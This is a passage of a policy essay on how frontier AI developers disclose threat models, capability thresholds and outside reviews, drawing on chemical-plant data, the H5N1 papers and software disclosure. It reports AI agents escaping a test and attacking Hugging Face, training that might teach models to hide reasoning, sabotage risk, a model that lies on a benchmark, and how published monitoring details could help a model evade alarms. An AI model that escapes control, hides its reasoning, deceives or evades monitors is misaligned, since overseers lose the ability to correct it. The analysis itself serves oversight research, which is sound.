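Since 2017 the EPA has reversed its policy on the less sensitive parts of the plans every time the presidency has changed parties. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) gives the history. In January 2017 the agency required plants to give hazard information to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in 2019, saying it had given too little weight to security. In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend a lot of time within six miles of a plant, a radius that covers 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic releases.

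In March 2024 the EPA also put most of the data online, covering nearly 12,000 plants but leaving out the worst-case scenarios. It had taken the site down by late April 2025. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters argued in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) that restoring it would save lives. EHN reports in *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* that the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for the removal, citing security.

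The EPA proposed a compromise in February 2026. Plants would no longer have to answer requests, and a new version of the website would have no map and would let users search only by county or plant name. The site was still offline when the EPA last updated *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* in July, and the rule was still a proposal in November, according to The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026). The worst-case scenarios remain in the reading rooms, which the EPA concedes are few, even in large states, and generally far from the people who live near the plants.

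After 26 years, there is still little evidence on the question Congress asked. The EPA knows of no new data linking the disclosure of sensitive information from the plans to crime. It also cites a 2021 study that found 84 deliberate attacks on chemical and petrochemical sites worldwide, with no terrorist attack on such a site in North America since the 1970s. But the full scenarios never went online, and the website lasted only about a year, so this record can't show that publishing everything would have been safe.

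The evidence that disclosure prevents accidents is also indirect. The EPA still relies on its 2000 assessment. Newer reviews found that people who receive information before a disaster know more about what to do and are more willing to do it, but the reviews did not measure whether fewer of them die.

The address search gives a family the answer it needs without giving a terrorist a list of targets. An AI developer or regulator could offer hospitals a similar tool that lets them enter their region and find out how many days without power to prepare for.

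Trusted networks also need maintenance. In a 2023 survey, states listed 2,554 active local emergency planning committees and 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status. When a committee stops meeting, nobody receives the information that only it is allowed to share.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, virologists in Rotterdam and in Madison, Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

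That December, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Health officials and researchers who needed those details would receive them privately. This is almost the same as the Forum's division between findings to make public and methods to share within trusted networks.

The plan to share the details only with a trusted network failed largely because no such network existed. Nobody had settled who would qualify, who would decide or how to keep recipients from passing the details on. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay, partly because they saw no quick way to build such a system. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported the Madison paper unanimously and the Rotterdam paper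 by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

The board also started late, after the Rotterdam team had described its result at a conference in September 2011. The most important idea, that the virus could gain this ability at all, was therefore already public. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) use the dispute as one example of how badly existing security rules handle dangerous biological information. They recommend assessing the hazard before the research begins, asking how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclosing the results in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

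No attack is known to have used the papers. Health agencies have since treated the mutations as warning signs when examining new bird flu samples, but nobody can say whether this has prevented an outbreak. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how restrictions fail than of whether publication was right. A developer that plans to withhold part of a biological threat model should arrange who will receive that part before running the tests.

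### Software flaws

Computer security has come closest to an agreed procedure, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company responsible for the program. The company has a fixed period to repair the flaw before the finder publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the company meets the deadline, the team gives users another 30 days to install the repair before publishing.

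Without the deadline, companies can leave a flaw unfixed for years. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. This is direct evidence that disclosure makes companies fix flaws, and the chemical case offers no such direct evidence.

There is also direct evidence that disclosure helps attackers. In 2006, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks rose sharply when a company repaired a previously unknown flaw, and then declined. The repair shows attackers where the flaw is, and some users take weeks to install it.

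Secrecy failed badly in 2017. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept its method of exploiting it secret. Somebody obtained the method and published it in April, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. In May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The method had leaked from a very small trusted network, and many victims had not installed the two-month-old patch.

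An AI developer can often act faster than Microsoft could. Calder runs its filter on its own computers, so a repair protects every customer at once and a short deadline is reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may share a vulnerability more widely after they have fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months. But this sharing is optional, and 12 months is longer than many models stay current. Anthropic came closer to good software practice when it corrected the filters that had not run for eleven months and then described the failure.

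The procedure works less well for flaws that can't be fixed before the deadline. A developer can't update a stolen copy of Calder-3. Power companies may need years to replace old equipment, and a population can't be protected against a new virus in 90 days. For flaws like these, the deadline should trigger a review of whether publication is safe, rather than automatic publication.

### Four questions

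After the September 11 attacks in 2001, federal agencies took maps and other geographic data off their websites. *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 study by Baker, Lachman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, developed a framework for deciding which data needed restricting. According to RAND's summary of the work, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, the researchers examined the 629 federal datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or at most six, looked both useful and unavailable elsewhere. The researchers had to guess what attackers need, but even if they missed several datasets for each one they found, most of the data could have stayed online.

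In a similar exercise for threat models, a developer should ask four questions about each item rather than about the document as a whole.

**Is it new?** The chemical case shows that a new arrangement of old facts has to count as new. For example, a reliable, searchable ranking can be new even if every entry is already public.

Whether publishing a threat model would help attackers depends partly on how specific it is. A developer can disclose that the model helps with the planning stage without publishing the instructions the model gave, which would provide attackers with a method.

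Whether an attacker could use published information depends on who the attacker is and whether a fix exists. Anyone with a computer can copy a trick for getting past a filter, but most people couldn't use a paper on flu in ferrets.

**Is it useful to defenders?** Defenders include people who check the developer's reasoning and people who protect hospitals and power grids. The developer should be able to name who would act on the item and what they would do.

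If an item is new, specific and usable, the developer should keep it from the public until the danger has passed, and send it privately to any defenders who need it sooner. If the item clearly lacks at least one of those qualities and is useful to someone, the developer should publish it. The state laws let developers redact for public safety but contain no such test, so companies currently apply their own.

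Calder's figures can be used to weigh a close case. With the safeguards in place, the yearly chance of the blackout is 0.4%, made up of the original 0.3% and the remaining 0.1 percentage points. At 200 deaths per blackout, that is 0.8 expected deaths a year (0.004 × 200). Suppose hospitals read the outline scenario, store more fuel and reduce the toll to 150. Publication then saves lives on balance unless it raises the yearly chance of the blackout above 0.53% (0.8/150), an increase of one third.

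A short outline of an obvious danger is very unlikely to help attackers. The stage-by-stage annex might help them, and publishing it would not save any more patients, because a hospital would buy the same amount of fuel whether or not it knew how the attackers got in.

### Three scenarios

The table applies the questions to the full threat model (level 3 of Calder's table) for three kinds of scenario. In each, the developer could safely publish an outline.

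| | A novice makes a known biological agent | Criminals black out a region | A model evades its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New? | Yes, where it shows which steps AI now makes easier | Partly, since security firms already publish many methods | Often, because few outsiders know how developers monitor their models |
| Specific? | Very, if it explains how to correct failed steps | Only if it names equipment or an unrepaired flaw | Yes, about the developer's own systems |
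| Usable by an attacker? | By few people, but with no quick repair | By many people, until somebody repairs the flaw | Hardly by a criminal, but possibly by a model |
| Useful to defenders? | To a small number of them | To thousands | To other developers and outside researchers |

The biological scenario justifies the most secrecy. The companies that make DNA to order, health agencies and a few specialists can act on the details of each step, and a developer could reach all of them privately. Everyone else mainly needs to know what kind of person the model could help, how much it helped in tests and what the developer has done about it. Calder could publish all of this without naming an agent or a technique. It should also be careful about listing the steps where the model helped least, because the list could show an attacker which skills to recruit.

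Calder should publish more about the blackout, because so many organisations have to prepare for it. Emergency planners need details such as how long the blackout would last and how much warning they would get, and these don't tell a criminal how to get into a control system. Calder should report any specific flaw to the equipment's manufacturer and publish it once power companies have had time to install a fix. It could also publish how many attackers it assumes and how skilled they are, because researchers need this to judge the 40-hour threshold and criminals already know their own numbers and skills.

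Loss of control fits the Forum's tiers worst because the Forum wrote them for biology. A terrorist gains very little from reading how a model might tamper with its successor's training, but outside researchers gain a lot, since experts disagree most about this threat and developers have the least experience with it. Developers should therefore publish nearly the whole threat model, including how they think their own monitoring could fail.

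The exception is exact information about the monitoring, such as which actions trigger an alarm. The attacker in this scenario is the model, and developers train models on large parts of the internet, so a model could learn from its own developer's report how to avoid the alarms. Redacting the public version isn't enough, because a model may also see internal files, as Mythos 5 did when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. To hide these details from a model, a developer has to keep them out of both the training data and the files the model can open.

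## Should capability thresholds be public, and do published ones hold?

A capability threshold is among the safest parts of an assessment to publish, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that Calder wants stronger safeguards at 40 hours rather than at 100. The benefit of publishing it is less clear, because the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides what happens next.

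### The same ability, different risks

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds, such as SB 53's 10^26 operations, and from risk thresholds, which set the probability and severity of harm that somebody will tolerate. For example, British nuclear regulators treat the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

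Two models with the same ability can carry very different risks if their safeguards differ. Suppose four developers each release a model that just reaches Calder's 40-hour threshold. Without safeguards, each model would add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout that kills 200 people. The table assumes that the added risk falls in proportion to the share of skilled attempts that the safeguards stop. All figures are invented.

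| How the developer releases the model | Attempts stopped | Added yearly chance of a blackout | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 0% | 0.6 points | 1.2 |
| Behind a weak filter | 50% | 0.3 points | 0.6 |
| Behind Calder's filter | 81% | 0.11 points | 0.23 |
| Behind a strong filter, to vetted customers only | 95% | 0.03 points | 0.06 |

All four developers could truthfully announce that their model had reached the 40-hour threshold, yet the downloadable model adds 20 times as much risk as the one for vetted customers. If a government tolerated at most 0.2 percentage points of added risk, only the last two releases would be acceptable.

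Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company set its capability threshold by deciding how much risk it will tolerate, modeling how the harm could come about, and looking for the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.2 points and a filter that stops 81% of attempts, Calder could accept a model that would add as much as 1.05 points without safeguards (0.2/0.19). With a filter that stops only half, it could accept only 0.4 points (0.2/0.5), which a model at the 40-hour threshold already exceeds. So readers can't judge the threshold unless they know which safeguards it assumes and how much risk the company tolerates.

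The researchers would use a risk threshold as only one input to this choice, partly because a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates of risk.

### A promise made before the result

The main argument for publishing a threshold before testing is that the developer can't then change it unnoticed after seeing the results. If Calder could choose its threshold after seeing its own team's 46% and the outside evaluator's 57%, it could choose 60% and report that the model was safely below it. If its actual threshold of 50% has been on its website since January, Calder has to accept that the model crossed it, dispute the evaluator's test, or change the number in public. An employee, a journalist or the Attorney General can then compare its response with what it promised.

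California came close to requiring this by law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July 16 hearing, that the bill focused on tests and safeguards, while developers were reporting in terms of thresholds. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee reasoned that outside experts could check the developers' reports by testing models against the same thresholds.

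The bill's author agreed to an amendment that would have required developers to publish their thresholds "in specific detail", along with how they would test for each one and what they would do if a model reached it. The report on every new model would have stated whether the model had reached a threshold, what the developer had done about it, and why the evidence supported that conclusion. The amendment classed the first time a model reached a given threshold as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had 15 days to report to the Attorney General.

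Little of this survived until September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists how legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't mention thresholds by name, only "simplifying disclosure requirements" and limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. But under the new text, which became law, developers must describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds", and reaching a threshold is no longer an incident. This most naturally means that they must still disclose the thresholds themselves, though a reluctant developer could argue that describing its method is enough.

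Singer and colleagues say that one choice California still has to make in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be. The Legislature gave officials no general power to make rules about this, so they would have to settle it mainly through guidance and enforcement.

### Anthropic drops its if-then commitments

Anthropic's original policy tied each threshold to a set of safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3, released in February 2026, moved away from that implied promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, gives his own reasons for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

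One reason was that Anthropic could not have kept the promise. The next thresholds seemed to require protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in that time without pausing development, potentially for years.

He also thinks that a pause by one company would probably do no good, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity and the public might not believe the alarm. A company can lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. Anthropic had been in this position since May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards against novices seeking chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling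 evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky's last reason is the most relevant to disclosure. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required a very damaging slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expects it to find it easier to be honest in risk reports that don't automatically trigger such consequences.

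A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic had predicted that Anthropic would change the security requirements before it had to meet them, and employees had dismissed the prediction. The critic therefore considers the new version a meaningful breach of a promise, even though the text always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but he wants people to judge each change on its merits. He adds that Anthropic did not simply revise the policy at will, since this change took a year of effort.

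Karnofsky makes a good case that the old commitment was badly designed. The critic is still right that it was worth little, because it did not hold when the thresholds came near and it became clear how hard it would be to keep, which is when such commitments are meant to matter. Because the old policy was public, outsiders noticed the change and the person responsible had to explain it at length. That is a real benefit, but a much weaker one than a pause.

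### OpenAI's missing tiers

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in every category, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged in September that the company had never assigned any. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the tiers were missing from the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, with each release.

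OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the new document explains how its practices fit the regulations.

This reply is somewhat convincing for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the old framework, and the definition of Critical nearly matches that of the new framework's third tier, so readers could work out the missing tier. They couldn't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI's models had escaped onto the internet during an internal test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. So the public had no rating for the danger that OpenAI had most recently demonstrated.

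The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), that model had reached the High threshold for cyber risk, but OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI answered that these were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune also reported that OpenAI conceded the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report for the same model. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but setting a threshold in advance does much less to constrain a company if it can clarify the threshold in the document that announces the result.

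California sued OpenAI in November, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's Department of Justice had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which adds that the department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling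 its investigations. If it did, officials might struggle to find out why the tiers were missing.

### Thresholds that changed what a company did

Astra is also the best example of a published threshold having an effect. OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

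Further tests removed the doubt. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra discovered and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold, and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026), at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

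The threshold explains only part of what OpenAI did that summer. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to the attack on Hugging Face, which would have given it reason to tighten its controls even without the threshold. The company also decided for itself that the new safeguards were sufficient. Still, it had published a description of a dangerous ability, recognised that ability in its own model and accepted a delay without redefining the threshold.

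Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are an earlier example. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like its policy. Such filters need work from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave those teams a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and the critic estimates that about ten hours' work still gets past any model's defences. The filters were also not running on the contractors' platforms for the first eleven months, so the threshold did not ensure that they were used everywhere.

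xAI set the most precise threshold of the three companies and seems to have ignored it within a week. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. xAI then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The number did nothing to stop the release, but it allowed anyone to see the conflict without access to xAI's files.

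### The incentive not to look

A threshold that works gives the developer a reason not to find out whether its model has crossed it. Suppose that Calder has only its own team's score of 46% and believes there is a 60% chance that more thorough testing would push the score past 50%. Crossing the threshold would delay the release by three months and cost $300 million. Testing harder therefore has an expected cost of $180 million (0.6 × $300 million), before Calder pays a single tester. (These figures are invented too.)

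SB 53 does little to offset this. It punishes a company for misleading the public about what it knows but sets no minimum standard for how thoroughly it must test, so Calder may be legally safer knowing less. If the state would discover one inadequate test in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion before Calder saved money by testing properly.

Karnofsky proposes making the consequences milder. If crossing the threshold cost Calder $20 million in extra safeguards and no delay, the expected cost of testing harder would fall to $12 million, and the company could afford to be honest. This is a serious argument, and it explains why a threshold with a severe penalty can produce worse information than one without. But milder consequences also give up much of the protection, because if the model is too dangerous to release, the public gets an accurate report of the danger but nobody has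 removed it.

Another remedy is a law that would treat any model as having crossed the threshold until adequate tests showed otherwise. Calder would then be certain to face the $300 million delay if it didn't test. Thorough testing would give it a 40% chance of avoiding the delay, for an expected saving of $120 million, less the cost of the tests. OpenAI applied a version of this rule to itself in August, when it strengthened its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level.

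Such a rule works only if someone other than Calder decides what counts as an adequate test. Otherwise the company could run an easy one and claim to have complied. At a minimum, the law would have to specify when developers must test, such as before using a model widely inside the company, and require them to draw out the model's full abilities. An outside evaluator who wouldn't lose $300 million by reporting 57% should also run part of the test.

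### Vague, movable or mistaken thresholds

A company that must keep its promises has a reason to make them vague. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI would have avoided both complaints if its framework had promised only to consider relevant risks. It would help to have a stricter requirement, like the one in the July amendment, that developers state each threshold, its test and the resulting action. Legislators could also borrow from insurance law, in which courts generally read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. If a developer's framework has two reasonable readings, the more cautious one could apply until the developer publishes a clarification, which could cover only later models.

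Developers sometimes have an honest reason to leave a threshold vague. Nobody knows exactly which test result shows that a model could evade its developer's control, so a precise number would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The developer can still describe the threshold in words and commit to specific tests. Calder, for example, might be unable to define "reliable evasion", but it could promise to run a named set of tests before each release and publish the results.

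The ability to move a threshold is a harder problem, because some thresholds should move. Karnofsky warns that a commitment can keep a company doing work that no longer improves safety. He worries, for instance, that Anthropic's emphasis on protecting its models from theft drew effort away from more ordinary security. A fixed threshold can also become too lax. If criminals learned to use models better, a 30-hour model in 2027 might be as dangerous as a 40-hour model is today.

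Readers can more easily tell a correction from an excuse if the developer publishes its reasons before the change takes effect, which California does not require. Because the reasons don't show what difference the change made, the developer should also report new models against the old threshold for a year or so. If Calder raised its threshold from 40 hours to 100 and its next model fell between the two, it would have to report that the model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one. This would take little extra work, since Calder would already have the test results. The threshold in force when the company began to train a model could also govern that model's release, unless the change made the threshold stricter. Calder could then correct a mistake for future models, but it couldn't apply a looser threshold to a model that had just crossed the old one.

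### Who should choose the number?

Even a developer that keeps all its promises is still assessing its own models. The Dukakis Institute thinks OpenAI disclosed Astra's abilities unusually well, including facts against the company's own interest. But it objects that "Critical" is a threshold on OpenAI's own scale, and nobody outside can tell how it compares with another company's. The institute proposes a public registry of the models that have crossed significant thresholds, with the evaluations behind each classification and the safeguards required for release. A registry would make a missing tier harder to overlook, but the ratings in it wouldn't be comparable if every company used its own scale.

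Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it. But copying a limit from another industry would be a mistake. Suppose the 400,000 households in Calder's scenario contain a million people. Without safeguards, Calder-3 would cause 1.2 expected deaths a year among them, or an annual risk of 1.2 in a million for each person. That is barely above the level British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable, and Calder's filter brings it well below. A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for 200 people dying at once, so a government would need a separate limit for large disasters.

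Governments are even less ready to set capability thresholds. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in comments on a proposed federal framework that no agreed methods existed for evaluating loss of control, self-improving AI, or even cyber and CBRN abilities. Under the proposal, a federal body would develop these methods later with the companies it would evaluate. If Congress set a numerical threshold in law before the tests existed, companies could meet it by choosing a convenient test, and the threshold might displace stricter state requirements.

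Governments or a standards body could begin with common tests and leave the thresholds to the companies for now. If every developer ran its models on the same simulated attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same rules for outside testers, readers could see that Calder acts at 40 hours and its competitor at 100. The competitor would then have to defend the difference. Officials would also learn how scores relate to incidents, which they need to know before they can set sensible thresholds themselves. The tests would need regular replacement, because a test can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100%, as Astra did.

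Some companies say they want more than transparency. OpenAI argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). Karnofsky would have governments enforce something closer to drug approval, in which a developer has to make the case that its risks are low but can choose how. He doesn't believe a voluntary policy will lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. Astra's delay of several weeks doesn't refute him, since OpenAI was already close to having the safeguards it needed. Nobody has yet seen what a developer does when it crosses a published threshold and the safeguards would take years.

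## Who should see what the public cannot, and when?

A grid operator will probably never read the annex in which Calder describes each stage of the attack, but someone who has read it could tell the operator whether the 40-hour threshold makes sense. Confidential disclosure can support public trust in this way if the person with access understands the material and is free to publish unwelcome conclusions.

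Outside review has already worked at least twice. According to Brinsa, METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report and suggested that describing the research speed-up as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. Readers learned that the conclusion was probably right but that the published argument didn't support it, which a company is unlikely to say about its own report.

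The reviews also show that a report with no redactions can still leave out a lot. In the updated version of that review, METR drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier assessment. A reader of the Risk Report would not have known to ask for any of those answers.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It wanted to know whether these agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure:

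1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.
2. Each company also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and whether METR could attach the company's name to them.
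5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it.

METR opened the public report by stating that, apart from the gaps it explicitly noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this lets readers rely on an incomplete document without seeing what is missing.

METR acknowledges the arrangement's weaknesses. A company could leave the pilot for any reason before it approved the release of any of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started. If the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, those that remain will make the industry look better than it is. METR could solve this by naming the participants at the start, though some might then refuse to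 join.

The redaction statement also covers less than it seems to. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the text doesn't mark where they were. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

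METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Money isn't the constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public should receive. A legal right of access would probably help more than a standard, because an assessor could then offend a company and still examine its models the following year.

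Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic has written detailed rules for outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and their revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors must not have relatives, partners or housemates there. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the financially disinterested body that can appoint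 most of the board.

The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

These are good rules, but they bind Anthropic in only two situations. One is when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own judgement therefore helps determine whether anyone has to check it. In August Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, so the reviews METR published that autumn were apparently voluntary.

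The second is when the Trust asks for a review, which it can do for any report. This could close the gap, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not yet asked for one.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what a reviewer can do with good access. Anthropic had argued that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage its work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. METR compared the redacted text with the original and asked four questions, which Anthropic has since written into its policy:

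- How much did Anthropic remove?
- Are its stated reasons sound?
- Is the balance between secrecy and transparency reasonable?
- Does any redaction affect a point on which the reviewer disagrees?

Anthropic's redactions were small, and it marked each one. They covered topics such as how it trains models and filters their data. Anthropic redacted text either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial information when the public benefit did not justify disclosure. METR agreed with these decisions. The only redactions it considered material were the estimates and details showing how much the models differed from each other and from an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that METR had received such an estimate, although METR could not verify it.

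METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned whether training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure to do so had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been honest, so follow-up questions are worthwhile even with a company nobody suspects of lying.

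METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is excellent, because a company trying to mislead a reviewer would have to rely on staff who didn't know what answers it had given.

METR's terms have varied a lot between assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October 2026 review under an agreement that let Anthropic veto it. They expect different terms in future, following a newer Anthropic announcement on independent evaluators. For its November assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could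 not discuss.

| Assessment | What METR saw | What the company could block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | The unredacted report, further answers and one employee | Confidential information; Anthropic read the review first and changed nothing |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Non-public facts, but not the report itself |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Any part of the review, or all of it; Anthropic blocked nothing |
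| Research speed-up, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Any non-public fact, but METR could reveal that it had done so |
| A full review under Anthropic's policy | The whole report, except for legal redactions | Confidential information |

Reviewers should at least have the right to disclose that a company has redacted evidence. Without that right, the public would not know that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in November. Readers still had to trust METR's interpretation. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A veto does harm even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell what the reviewer decided not to write.

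### Models that only the company uses

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before its release, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Inside the company, a model may have access to training systems and security controls, and some staff use versions without the usual safety filters. The confidential summaries that states receive should cover these risks, but the statutes largely let the developer decide what to include.

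*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what companies should report about the models they use internally. The proposal covers any model that a company uses for sensitive work, such as training or testing other models, even if the public can use it too.

| What to report | Benefit | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
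| **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, their scores on AI research tasks, and their share of the computing used to run models | Outsiders can see how fast models and automation are advancing | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may race to catch up; frequent testing is a burden | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish relative figures |
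| **Usage:** the models' tasks, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an accident could spread | Competitors learn how the company works; heavy automation may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted third parties |
| **Safeguards:** monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and tests for misalignment | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn what to evade | Publish the general approach to alignment, but keep the monitoring set-up confidential |
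| **Governance:** banned uses, who has access, and how staff can raise concerns | Outsiders can see whether the company has considered the main threats | A company may avoid examining itself too closely, or excuse its practices by pointing to a worse competitor | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

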